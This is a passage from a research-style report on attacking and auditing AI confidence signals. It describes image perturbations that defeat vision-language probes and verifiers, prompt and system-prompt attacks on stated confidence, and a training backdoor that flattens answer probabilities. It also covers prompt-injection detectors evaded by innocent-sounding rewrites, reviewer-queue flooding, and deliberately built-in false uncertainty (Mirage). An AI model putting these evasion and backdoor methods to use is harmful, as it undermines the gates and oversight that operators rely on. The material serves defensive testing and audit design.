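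The researchers left out the other five readings because they had no separate set of cases for deciding which scores counted as high, so it is unclear how well this attack would work on those readings.

An attack could leave the answer unchanged but still greatly change the probabilities that the model gave to other words. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore limited how far the whole probability distribution could move at each word of the answer. Under the looser of two limits, 62% of the damage to the answer-end probe remained on average, and its AUROC stayed below 0.5 in all 12 combinations. Under the tighter limit, 36% remained, and the AUROC stayed below 0.5 in only four combinations, three of them with Gemma. Gemma is the most worrying case because, even under the looser limit, answers sampled from it varied no more than without an attack, yet at least 83% of the damage remained.

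Training the probes to resist the attack did not solve the problem. The researchers trained new probes on attacked images and penalised them when their scores moved. On Gemma's yes-or-no questions, the lightest penalty gave an AUROC of 0.865 without an attack and 0.061 with one. The heaviest penalty raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered it to 0.629 without one. The best result under attack in any combination was 0.536, below the modest target of 0.55 set in advance. Retrained probes can at best ignore the activations that the attack moves. Retraining the model itself might work better, but the researchers didn't try it.

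### When a gate is worse than no gate

The study also simulated a confidence gate based on the combined reading, with a threshold set to accept 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. The researchers kept that threshold during the attack, which used images altered to distort a different signal, the probability of the answer's words. In the worst case, InternVL on the yes-or-no questions, the gate accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. The lowest figure was 4.4%, for Gemma on GQA.

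Half the answers in the test were wrong, so the researchers adjusted the results to each model's normal error rate. In 8 of the 12 combinations, the answers the attacked gate accepted were less accurate than the answers overall. When the researchers aimed the attack at the gate's own score, this happened in all 12.

In the worst combination, the model is normally right 89.5% of the time, close to the 90% in the thousand-case example. The gate in that example deferred 80 wrong answers. Suppose an attacker raises the confidence scores of 68 of them (85%) above the threshold and lowers the scores of 68 accepted right answers below it.

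| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 762 | 88 | 850 |
| Deferred to reviewers | 138 | 12 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The accuracy of the accepted answers falls from 97.6% to 89.6% (762 of 850), below the 90% that the company would get by accepting everything. The break-even point is 65 swaps. The reviewers now find 12 errors in their 150 cases, whereas a random selection of 150 would contain about 15.

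A manager who tracks the model's accuracy and the number of deferrals will see no change, because the model is still right 900 times and the gate still defers 150 cases. But the share of errors in the review queue falls from 53% to 8%, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in the model.

The gate in the study did even worse, with accepted accuracy falling from 96.1% to 65.4%, partly because it was much stricter. The published figures imply that it accepted only about 29% of the right answers even without an attack, so the wrong answers it let in made up a larger share of the answers it accepted.

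### Asking a separate model

Another option is to have a second, independently trained model judge from the image and question whether the answer is right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested 12 pairs of answering models and verifiers, giving the attacker more and more access to the verifier. Even with full access, the attacker had to keep the answering model's reply the same. The table shows the verifier's average AUROC.

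| What the attacker can use | All 12 pairs | Nine pairs with an exact test |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| Only the answering model | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| The verifier's accept-or-reject decisions | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| The verifier's scores, with 600 queries | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Everything inside the verifier | 0.287 | 0.223 |

The right-hand column leaves out the three pairs with Molmo as the verifier. The researchers' copy of Molmo's image processing did not quite match the original, and this mismatch weakened the strongest attack on those pairs.

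An attacker who could reach only the answering model reduced the verifier's AUROC to about 0.57, while the answering model's own signal fell to around 0.05 on the same images. The verifiers were more robust, but they were poor judges even before the attack. Seeing the verifier's decisions helped the attacker no more than having no access to it, within the margin of error, but seeing its scores helped much more. An operator who uses a verifier therefore has good reason to keep its scores private and limit how often anyone can query it.

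Verifiers were most robust on cases where they were already confident, because the allowed change could not move those scores across the threshold. An attacker who saw only the verifier's decisions needed a median of 132 queries to first reverse a decision by the strongest verifier, compared with 52 to 63 for weaker ones.

### How far the results reach

The main attack on the vision-language models requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model and can calculate gradients through it. The attack also has to build a new change for each image. A single change applied to every image did barely more damage than random noise. Altered images reduced the AUROC of one model's word probabilities by 0.44 to 0.76, but the same images reduced another model's by at most 0.05. On classifiers, by contrast, attacks prepared on one network often worked to some extent on others.

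Anyone who can download an open model has white-box access to it. A company that builds a gate on such a model can keep its own probe secret, but the gate experiment suggests that secrecy would often not be enough, since images aimed at the word probabilities also got past a gate that used other signals from the same model. Large commercial models are harder to attack because their owners do not release them. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) reports some success in disrupting commercial models with images prepared on open ones, but the changes to the images had no size limit and were meant to garble the output, so this is weak evidence about attacks that keep the answer fixed.

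The four models are also small compared with the leading ones, and most of the answers were only a few words long. The researchers tried longer answers too, with a median length of 77 to 97 tokens (words or pieces of words) for three models and about 25 for Molmo. The attack still pushed the two main probes below 0.5 for Gemma and Molmo, but they stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 for InternVL and LLaVA. The researchers could not explain the difference. Word probabilities failed on all four models.

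All the changes were digital, and nobody printed an altered picture and photographed it again. At 8/255, a person who looked closely could notice the changes in a minority of the images.

Finally, the main results don't cover confidence measured by agreement among several sampled answers, or confidence that the model states in words. Agreement may be harder to attack because the attacker has to influence many answers at once, but the 2023 attacks did this to repeated runs of image classifiers. A tester should therefore make agreement a target of the attack before relying on it.

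## Testing the confidence of language models

An attacker can change pixels too slightly for anyone to see, but changing text means swapping words, adding typing errors or inserting new passages, any of which can alter the question. A drop in the model's confidence may therefore be justified, which makes false doubt harder to identify than in the image attacks, where Khanmohammadi and colleagues reversed confidence rankings without changing a character of the answers. But a language model may process text from thousands of people, and an attacker can write some of it without special software.

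### Three signals and four ways to reach them

Operators mostly choose among three confidence signals: the probabilities of the answer's tokens, agreement among repeated samples, and the model's stated confidence.

An adversary may be able to alter the question, a document the system retrieves before answering, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or the training data. The table marks the entries that researchers have tested. The others follow from how the signals work.

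| Way in | Token probabilities | Agreement among samples | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Attacks that cause wrong answers tend to lower them (tested) | Odd formatting spreads the answers (tested) | Changed words and typing errors lower it (tested) |
| Retrieved document | A planted claim can make a wrong answer more probable | Every run reads the same claim, so the runs can agree on it | The text can sound certain or doubtful, or contain instructions |
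| System prompt | One change affects every user's answers | One change affects every user's answers | Added words lower it on many questions at once (tested) |
| Training data | A hidden trigger flattens them (tested) | The same trigger should spread the answers | Examples can teach the model to sound sure or unsure |

Agreement between repeated runs is a poor defence against planted documents. If a retrieved page gives a false date and the model relies on it, ten runs will probably all repeat that date. If they do, the agreement score will be 100% even though the date is wrong, because the score measures only how consistently the model reads the page.

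Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities, so these are harder for an outsider to observe than stated confidence. Anyone who can query the model can ask it how confident it is, so an attacker can try a change, read the new number and try again.

### Lowering stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, automated this trial and error. They mainly attacked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, using 200 questions from each of three sets, one of them medical. In some attacks, software removed each word in turn to find the ones that most affected the stated confidence, then replaced those with synonyms or misspellings. In others, it swapped, replaced or deleted words at random and kept the changes that helped the attack. They used an automatic measure to check that the new text stayed close in meaning to the original.

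The table gives average results for the random word changes at three points of attack. The worked example is a sample question and answer that shows the model how to report its confidence.

| Altered text | Average fall in confidence (points) | Cases with a fall | Average fall in those cases (points) | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 7.6 | 42.5% | 17.6 | 42.0% | 74.0% |
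| System prompt | 11.2 | 43.0% | 24.5 | 46.0% | 68.3% |
| Worked example | 9.0 | 43.3% | 17.6 | 54.6% | 80.2% |

The system prompt is probably even more vulnerable than this comparison suggests, because the first row covers four ways of asking for confidence, while the other two rows cover only the two most robust.

How the model was asked for its confidence made a large difference. When Llama-3-8B was asked to state its confidence in each step of its reasoning, its average confidence on one set of questions was 61%, and the attack lowered it in 52% of cases. When the model gave only an answer and a number, its average was 87%, and the attack worked in 19% of cases. Averaging the stated confidence over several runs did not reduce the attack's effect. On the same questions, the attack lowered that average by 10.8 points, compared with 4.1 points for a single run with the same reasoning instructions.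 Some of this difference may be chance, since an attack that keeps the lowest of several noisy readings will find some low ones anyway.

Obadinma and Zhu also searched for a string of words that would lower a model's confidence on any question when added to the system prompt. They started with random words about uncertainty, kept the strings that worked best, and recombined them over many rounds. The best strings lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by 10.3 points on average and by 29.5 in the worst setting, the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 30%". They lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by 1.6 points on average. A version written in more natural sentences lowered confidence by 3.4 points on Llama and 6.7 on GPT-3.5.

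Random words about uncertainty, chosen without any search, lowered average confidence by less than one point on either model. But they changed 45% of Llama's correct answers, compared with 56% for the optimised strings. Most of the answer changes in this test therefore came from the model's general instability, and an attacker could have caused them with little skill.

These frequent answer changes make the fall in confidence harder to interpret, because a lower score may be appropriate when a model changes its answer. Obadinma and Zhu found that confidence fell most when the answer changed, although attacks aimed only at confidence still worked when the answer stayed the same. A tester interested in false doubt should report cases with unchanged answers separately.

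The models are also old. In smaller tests on the stronger GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, the attacks lowered confidence by 4 to 7 points on average. They affected 27% to 47% of cases, typically lowering confidence in those cases by only 11 to 14 points. Even GPT-4o is now several generations out of date, so estimating how current models would perform requires testing them.

### Defences that changed the signal themselves

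Obadinma and Zhu tried several defences against the more natural strings. One used software to paraphrase the prompt, to try to break up the attacker's wording. In one setting, the paraphrased attack prompts lowered Llama's average confidence by 34.5 points, more than twice the largest drop the strings alone had caused in any setting. Another defence, SmoothLLM, which makes small random changes to the prompt, altered the stated confidence for 71.5% to 100% of unattacked prompts. Filters meant to catch suspicious prompts missed most of the harmful ones.

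The first two defences came from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safety training. A defender against jailbreaks can tolerate small changes in the output as long as the model still refuses, but a change of a few points in a confidence score may move a case across a confidence gate's threshold.

### Can an attacker raise stated confidence?

Obadinma and Zhu designed all their attacks to lower confidence. They write that raising it is possible, but that there is less room to do so because models are already very confident. Published tests that deliberately raise a text model's stated confidence without changing its answer are hard to find, but several of Obadinma and Zhu's other results suggest that such attacks could work.

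Adding phrases that asked the models to change how they expressed confidence caused very large shifts in it. Paraphrasing also raised confidence in some settings. On one set of questions where Llama-3-8B's average confidence was 43%, paraphrasing the unattacked prompts raised it by about 25 points. Nobody was trying to cause this increase, so an attacker who searched for the right wording might raise confidence further.

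An attacker can get wrong answers accepted even when there is little room to raise the model's confidence. If wrong answers average 90% confidence and the gate accepts answers above 95%, the attacker needs to add only about five points, and can pick the cases that are already close to the threshold.

An attacker who can make a model answer wrongly may not also have to raise its stated confidence, because that confidence may already stay high. Obadinma and Zhu compared stated confidence on ordinary sentences and on altered versions from an existing collection, which other researchers had designed to cause wrong answers. The alterations lower accuracy, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%. In another test, they removed words from questions one at a time, starting with the most important. Even with most of the question gone, average confidence stayed within 15 points of the original.

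Token probabilities may do better here. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) studied attackers who intercept and alter a question before it reaches the model. The model's token probabilities showed more uncertainty when these attacks produced a wrong answer than when it still answered correctly, and the paper proposes using this difference to detect successful attacks. Obadinma and Zhu found that their attacks widened the gap between stated confidence and token probabilities, so an overseer could treat a large gap as a warning. But the attackers in *Injecting Falsehoods* were not trying to keep the uncertainty low, and the dropout detector for images failed when attackers tried to do that.

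### A backdoor from 2024

An attacker who can train the model has much more control. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They retrained four open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained the trigger. The training minimised

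λ × (distance from equal probabilities, on triggered questions) + (error in reproducing the model's original answers)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term flattens the probabilities of the six options, and the second keeps the original answer on top. A model that gave its answer 95% might then give it 20% and each of the other options 16%. The answer is the same, but a gate would now defer it.

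With the simplest trigger, the attack succeeded on 97% to 100% of test questions. Zeng and colleagues counted any increase in uncertainty as a success, so this figure is a poor guide to how many cases would cross a threshold. The attack also worked on medical questions that were not in the training set, although the rate dropped to 57% on one of the four models. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, as an early demonstration that a model from an untrusted supplier can have a backdoor even if its accuracy and confidence are normal on clean questions.

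### Why reasoning models keep agreeing with themselves

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. This training may make agreement among samples less informative, even without an adversary.

Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, use a standard formula to explain why. In idealised training, the probability of each line of reasoning becomes

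new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model close to its earlier version. When β is small, a modest difference in reward produces a large difference in probability.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and initially gives the first a probability of 60%, which matches how often that answer is right. The training reward for the first answer is one unit higher than for the second, for reasons that don't make the first right more often.

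| Stage | Probability of the first answer | Chance that ten runs all give it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 0.6% |
| β = 1 | 80% | 11% |
| β = 0.5 | 92% | 42% |
| β = 0.25 | 99% | 89% |

In the last row, the overseer will usually see ten identical answers, though the answer is still right only 60% of the time. Rewording the question may not help, because the same training has also made the answers to the reworded version less varied.

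Biéchy and colleagues tested four reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on three sets of questions. They compared other methods with plain repeated sampling, at ten runs per question, on three measures of calibration, giving 36 comparisons for each method. Stated confidence was never significantly better than repeated sampling, and its expected calibration error was 8.6% higher on average. Rephrasing the question for each run was significantly better in 3 comparisons and significantly worse in 3.

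Del and colleagues found that combining stated confidence with agreement clearly improved discrimination. The result from Biéchy and colleagues is compatible with this, because they measured calibration and compared the two signals without combining them.

Biéchy and colleagues tried to widen the spread of answers again by applying formatting tricks from jailbreaks to harmless questions. Their two strongest versions lowered ECE by 14% and 16% on average with no significant loss of accuracy. The answers also became more varied, as they should if the explanation is correct. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the researchers could not observe whether the tricks undo the effect of training.

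The same tricks could serve an attacker who wants to create false doubt. They raised the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out the answers are, by 48% and 65% on average. But on easy mathematics questions, which the models answered correctly about 95% of the time, the tricks did not significantly harm accuracy or calibration. They seem to bring out doubt mainly where it is warranted, so an attacker would probably need something stronger to make easy questions look uncertain.

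### Attack detectors that are sure there is no attack

Many companies put a small detector in front of a language model to catch prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document or email to redirect the model. The detector gives each input a probability of being an attack. A low probability is a confidence signal too, since the system treats the input as safe.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of ordinary prompts would cause a false alarm, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. All three missed instructions that changed the form of the model's output, for example by making it answer in code or another language.

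The detectors' average confidence that the input was safe was between 99% and 100% on the attacks they missed. This may be partly due to the threshold. If a detector flags every input it rates more than 2% likely to be an attack, it must have rated every attack it missed at least 98% likely to be safe. The miss rate and the calibration error on attacks are therefore more informative than this average.

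For one detector and one kind of attack, the ordinary ECE was 0.06, which looks good, but the error on the attacks alone was 0.91. The test contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so the attacks could add only about

0.91 × 60/838 = 0.065

to the overall figure. With 60 attacks among 100,000 documents, they would add about 0.0005, even if the detector missed nearly all of them.

Biswas also ran the hidden instructions on two small open language models and found that the detectors had failed to flag most of the ones that worked. In a controlled experiment, the detectors flagged text that sounded harmful, largely regardless of whether someone had planted an instruction in it. Biswas then used a program with no access to the detectors' internals to rewrite attacks in innocent-sounding prose. This raised the miss rate to nearly 100%, and some of the rewritten attacks still worked. These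 results are the clearest evidence here that an opponent can create false confidence through text alone, although the detectors are far smaller than the models they protect.

### How often leading models guess

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. To measure how well current models do this, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its guessing rate, which the firm calls the "hallucination rate", is

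wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

GPT-6.2 Astra, covered in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), had a rate of 59% at maximum effort in November. The same firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort, so an operator needs the figure for the setting in use.

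A model can have a high guessing rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, the best result, and its net score (right minus wrong) is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Its guessing rate is about 57%, but about 87% of its answers are right, excluding partial ones. A low rate doesn't indicate wide knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a guessing rate of just 8%.

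Models have improved quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that were public or had become too easy and added new ones, so these figures are not directly comparable with later ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

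These tests did not involve an adversary. But an adversary who can choose the questions could pick ones the model is unlikely to know. A model with a guessing rate of 59% would then give a wrong answer more often than not, even if the adversary did nothing to manipulate its confidence. If the model's rate were 4%, the adversary would also have to find a way to make it guess.

### A test protocol

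An operator can test a language model's confidence signals as follows.

1. Collect questions with known answers from the system's real work, including some that the model gets wrong. Use the current model, with the same settings, documents and system prompt as in daily use.
2. Write an altered version of each input that deserves the same confidence as the original, and have a person confirm this. Also write a harmless rewording with about as many changes, as a control.
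3. Record the answer, stated confidence, agreement among samples and, where available, token probabilities for all three versions.
4. Search in both directions, raising confidence on wrong answers and lowering it on right ones. Aim at the signal that the gate uses, and repeat the search at every point an opponent could reach: the question, the retrieved documents and the system prompt.
5. Run the best altered inputs again from scratch, so that a lucky reading does not count as a success.
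6. Count how many cases cross the gate's threshold, and report those with unchanged answers separately. Include AUROC before and after, and the number of queries that each attack needed.

Suppose that the system from the thousand-case example gives these hypothetical results, with all answers unchanged.

| Version of the input | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | Right answers accepted (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
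| Original | 20 | 830 |
| Harmless rewording | 24 | 815 |
| Altered to raise confidence in wrong answers | 61 | not tested |
| Altered to lower confidence in right answers | not tested | 540 |

The attack lets through 41 more wrong answers than the original wording, but rewording alone accounts for 4 of them. It also sends 290 more right answers to the reviewers, and rewording alone accounts for 15 of those.

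The number of wrong answers limits how much the tester can learn about false confidence. If none of 100 wrong answers crosses the threshold, the true rate for that attack could still be as high as about 3%. A model that is right 90% of the time needs about 1,000 questions to produce 100 wrong answers, and one that is right 99% of the time needs about 10,000. More accurate models therefore need larger tests or harder questions.

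The operator should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model. GPT-6 Astra's successor arrived within about ten weeks, so a yearly test would mostly describe models that the company no longer uses.

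## Testing for false doubt: overloaded reviewers and abused abstention

Lowering a model's confidence in a correct answer does not make the answer wrong, so an adversary who creates false doubt benefits only from what happens to the deferred cases. An outsider can send reviewers more cases than they can read, so that they miss errors or legitimate cases are delayed. The operator can defer the cases of people it would rather not serve and blame the model's uncertainty.

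### When the queue overflows

In the thousand-case example, the gate defers 150 cases a day, 80 of them with wrong answers, and the reviewers can handle 200. Suppose an opponent pushes 250 more correct answers below the threshold.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 580 | 20 | 600 |
| Deferred to reviewers | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The reviewers read 200 of the 400 cases and, we assume, correct every error they see. If the other 200 are a random half of the queue and the company accepts them unreviewed, 40 more errors get through. Accepted errors rise from 20 to 60, even though the opponent has not tampered with any wrong answers.

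For *n* planted cases, where *n* is at least 50, the number of accepted errors is

20 + 80 × (1 − 200/(150 + n))

The first 50 planted cases only use up the spare capacity. Planting 100 cases leads to 36 accepted errors, 250 leads to 60, and 450 leads to about 73. Each additional planted case lets through about 0.4 errors just after the queue fills, but only 0.1 by the 250th case. An opponent therefore gets the most errors per planted case from a small flood, and a company that keeps its reviewers fully busy on normal days has no spare capacity to absorb one.

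The company doesn't have to pass the overflow unseen, but every alternative helps somebody.

| What the company does | Errors accepted that day | Effect on right answers | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 200 cases unseen, at random | 60 | None | Someone with a bad case in the queue |
| Makes 200 cases wait | 20 | About 160 delayed on the first day | Someone who gains from delay |
| Refuses 200 cases | 20 | About 160 refused | Someone who wants the service to fail |
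| Reviews the lowest scores first and passes the rest | 20 to 100 | None | Someone who controls how far the scores fall |
| Reviews all 400 in half the usual time | 40, if haste makes reviewers miss a quarter of the errors | None, if reviewers overturn no right answers | Someone whose bad case takes time to spot |

Delays continue after the attack ends. After five days the backlog is 1,000 cases, and reviewers who can handle 50 extra cases a day need another 20 working days to clear it.

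How well ranking the queue by confidence works depends on how low the opponent can push the planted cases' scores. If the planted cases sit just below the threshold, reviewers who start with the lowest scores reach all 150 original cases and find all 80 errors. If the opponent can push the planted cases to the bottom, reviewers spend the whole day on them and all 80 errors go through, as if there were no gate. Lowering the threshold until only 200 cases fall below it has the same two outcomes. Ranking by the money at stake is safer because an opponent can't change that order by altering the confidence scores, though many small errors may still get through.

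### Forcing a system into its fallback

Whatever takes over when a system abstains is its fallback, which may be a person, a simpler model or a refusal. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, describe what happens when an attacker triggers the fallback on purpose. If the system abstains on a share *a* of cases and a weaker method takes over, the average quality is

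(1 − a) × quality of the model + a × quality of the fallback

If a slower but reliable method takes over, quality holds up, but the average cost per case is

cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback

A person takes seconds or longer to handle a case that a model handles in milliseconds, which is roughly a thousand times as long. If cost is proportional to time, raising the deferral rate from 15% to 40% raises the average cost per case from 151 to 401 times the model's cost.

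Lorenz and colleagues attacked systems with a certifier, software that tries to prove that no change to the input within a set limit could alter the answer. When the proof fails, the system abstains. The attacker plants a backdoor by adding randomly labeled training images with a small white square in one corner. The network can't learn a stable answer for images with the square, so the certifier fails on them.

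In one test on handwritten digits, adding 1% of such images cut the share of answers the certifier could prove from 88.3% to 3.5% when the square was present. Images without the square gave almost the same results as before, so an ordinary evaluation would not reveal the backdoor. This version of the attack also ruined the model's accuracy on marked images. An attacker who controlled the training itself could avoid that loss. Accuracy on marked images then stayed at 98.6%, while the certified share fell by up to 95 points.

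Three existing defences did not solve the problem. Removing inactive parts of the network raised the certified share to only 38% on marked images, compared with 91% on clean ones. The other two detected nothing because they look for signs of a backdoor that favours a particular answer, and this backdoor favours none.

The networks were small, and certifiers work poorly on large ones even without an attack, so these figures are a weak guide to current systems. But Lorenz and colleagues draw advice from them that applies to any confidence gate, which is that the fallback must be able to handle the full load. Their example is an app store that uses a model to scan for malware and sends apps to staff when the model is unsure. If an attacker hides the trigger in a code library that many developers use, the staff can't keep up, and new apps and updates stop appearing.

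### Alarm floods in computer security

Attackers were flooding security analysts with false alarms long before AI systems reported confidence. The program Snort raises an alert when network traffic matches a known attack pattern. In the early 2000s, the tools Stick and Snot read Snort's list of patterns and sent harmless traffic that matched them. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) warns that such a flood can make the sensor lose alerts or stop working, or keep the analyst from picking out real attacks. *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (2008) says attackers may use the flood to hide a real break-in. *RADAMS* (2021) calls such attacks "informational denial-of-service". Reliable counts of break-ins hidden this way are hard to find.

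Many analysts are now so overloaded that an intruder may not need to create a flood of alerts. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that analysts cope by switching off whole categories of alert, skimming the list by severity and relying too heavily on the software's severity scores. An intruder whose activity is scored below the severity that analysts look at can go unnoticed.

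In a recent test, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sent a red team (testers who play the attackers) against two organisations that run critical infrastructure. According to Security Affairs' *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, the security staff at one of them were receiving thousands of false alarms, many ranked as more severe than the alerts the red team set off. When the staff finally looked at some of the real alerts, they couldn't work out who owned the system involved and marked the activity as a false alarm. The red team also read the security staff's email to see whether anyone had noticed.

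The second organisation did much better at the start. Antipov (2026) reports in *Поздравляем, ваш SOC ослеп* ("Congratulations, your security centre has gone blind") that three infected computers there set off alerts of only medium severity, and staff isolated them within minutes. CISA attributed the difference to how well each organisation had tuned its alerts and how quickly its staff could act, rather than to the security products. Two organisations are a small sample. The false alarms came from ordinary business activity, and an attacker who added more of them would have had an even easier time.

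An obvious remedy is to have a language model clear the queue. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated technology company with 26 types of attack, measuring the share of attacks each detection method found when limited to ten false alarms a day. Simple pattern matching found 73% of attacks when it raised 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1% when limited to 100. When the company's computer fleet grew tenfold and the limit on false alarms stayed the same, the share of attacks found fell by half.

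The language model removed 90% of the false alarms it was given, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. It dismissed more of them when attackers wrote innocent explanations into fields they controlled. Using a model this way can replace the analysts' false doubt with false confidence, because nobody looks at a case once the model has closed it.

Limiting the model's authority helped. In Canale's complete system, fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, so 80% of the detected attacks reached them whatever the model concluded. The system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgment. In three new simulations, the system found 57% of attacks and the model dismissed four. When Canale left some types of attack out of the tuning, the system found only 17% of those attacks. The simulated company also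 recorded everything perfectly, which real companies do not, so these results are probably best cases.

### Decoy drones

Russia has been draining Ukraine's air defences in a similar way. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two unarmed drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, that Russia has sent along with armed ones since 2024. Each carries a lens that makes it look enough like an armed Shahed drone on radar for defenders to treat it as a threat. According to media reports, half of the drones in these attacks are decoys.

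A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. At $500,000 a missile, the defender spends at least 50 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors, including one that costs $2,500. Shooting down a decoy may now cost less than building one, even if the defenders get no better at telling decoys from armed drones. Reviewers can apply the same idea by giving every deferred case a quick check before a full one.

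These figures concern missiles and money, not confidence scores. Maurin suggests that decoys could also fool automated classifiers, or at least use up the classifiers' capacity and analysts' attention before someone rejects the decoys. But Maurin calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", and notes that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake. Maurin founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

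### Doubt that the operator builds in

An operator who wants to abuse abstention can train the model to report false uncertainty, without having to flood reviewers. The hypothetical lender that wears down unwanted applicants with a long review could do this with Mirage, a method that Rabanser and colleagues devised to demonstrate the danger.

The lender picks a group of applicants and trains the model normally on everyone else. For the chosen group, it trains the model towards these probabilities:

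- right answer: ε + (1 − ε)/C
- each wrong answer: (1 − ε)/C

Here C is the number of possible answers, and ε is how much more probability the right answer gets than each wrong one. (This ε is not the perturbation budget from the image tests.) Suppose a loan model has two answers, "will repay" and "will not repay", and the lender sets ε to 0.2. For anyone in the group, the model learns to give the right answer a probability of 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 60% and the wrong one 40%. The model still favors the right answer, but a gate with a 90% confidence threshold defers all of these applicants.

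Choosing ε involves a trade-off. At zero, the two answers tie and the model starts making mistakes. In a test on credit data, the chosen group was people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. With ε at zero, the model's accuracy on this group fell from 94% to 51%, which an audit of accuracy would catch easily. With ε at 0.2, accuracy stayed at 94%. At 0.8, the model gives the right answer 90% confidence, and the lender has trouble separating the group from ordinary applicants. Rabanser and colleagues got good results with values between 0.1 and 0.2.

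### Auditing the scores without seeing the model

The same researchers propose an audit called Confidential Guardian. A model that is right 94% of the time when it reports 60% confidence is badly calibrated, and an auditor can measure that. But companies don't want to hand over their models, and an auditor who just asks a company for its model's confidence scores may be given made-up ones.

The audit therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

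1. The auditor supplies reference cases with known answers, and the company commits to its model in a way that prevents it from switching models during the audit.
2. The company runs the model on every case and proves that the scores came from the committed model.
3. The company sorts the cases into confidence bands and proves how far accuracy and confidence differ in each.
4. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below an agreed tolerance.

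Proving that the model ran correctly would not be enough, because a model with built-in doubt also runs correctly. Rabanser and colleagues show mathematically that someone can add neurons to a network that shift its scores for a chosen group and leave every other output unchanged. The auditor must also make sure the committed model is the one customers get.

The table shows four of their tests. In all four, Mirage barely changed accuracy but raised the expected calibration error (ECE).

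| Task | Share of cases in the chosen group | Accuracy without and with Mirage | ECE without and with Mirage | Gap in the targeted band | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.42 seconds |
| Income | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.73 seconds |
| Objects in photographs | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 | Under 333 seconds |
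| Age from a face | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 | 333 seconds |

The loan audit, with 9,000 reference cases, would take about an hour at this speed. The face audit, with 4,741 cases, would take 18 days and require the two sides to exchange about 6 terabytes of data. The researchers partly estimated the figures for images. They ran the proofs on a laptop, so better hardware would help, but much larger models would need far more computation.

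A suitable tolerance is hard to choose. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might allow an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, since no real model is perfectly calibrated. The manipulated loan and income models had ECEs of 0.029 and 0.023, so both would pass at 0.03. The audit checks each confidence band because the calibration gaps in the targeted bands were several times larger. A model can also fail without having been manipulated, so a failure should lead to an investigation rather than be treated as proof of manipulation.

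The audit's biggest weakness is its reference data. Suppose 20 of the lender's 1,000 applicants belong to the chosen group, and the model reports 60% confidence for all 20 but is correct on 19 of them. It also reports 60% for 10 other applicants, this time accurately, and is correct on 6. The table shows what an auditor sees among applicants given 60% confidence if the reference data include fewer of the chosen group.

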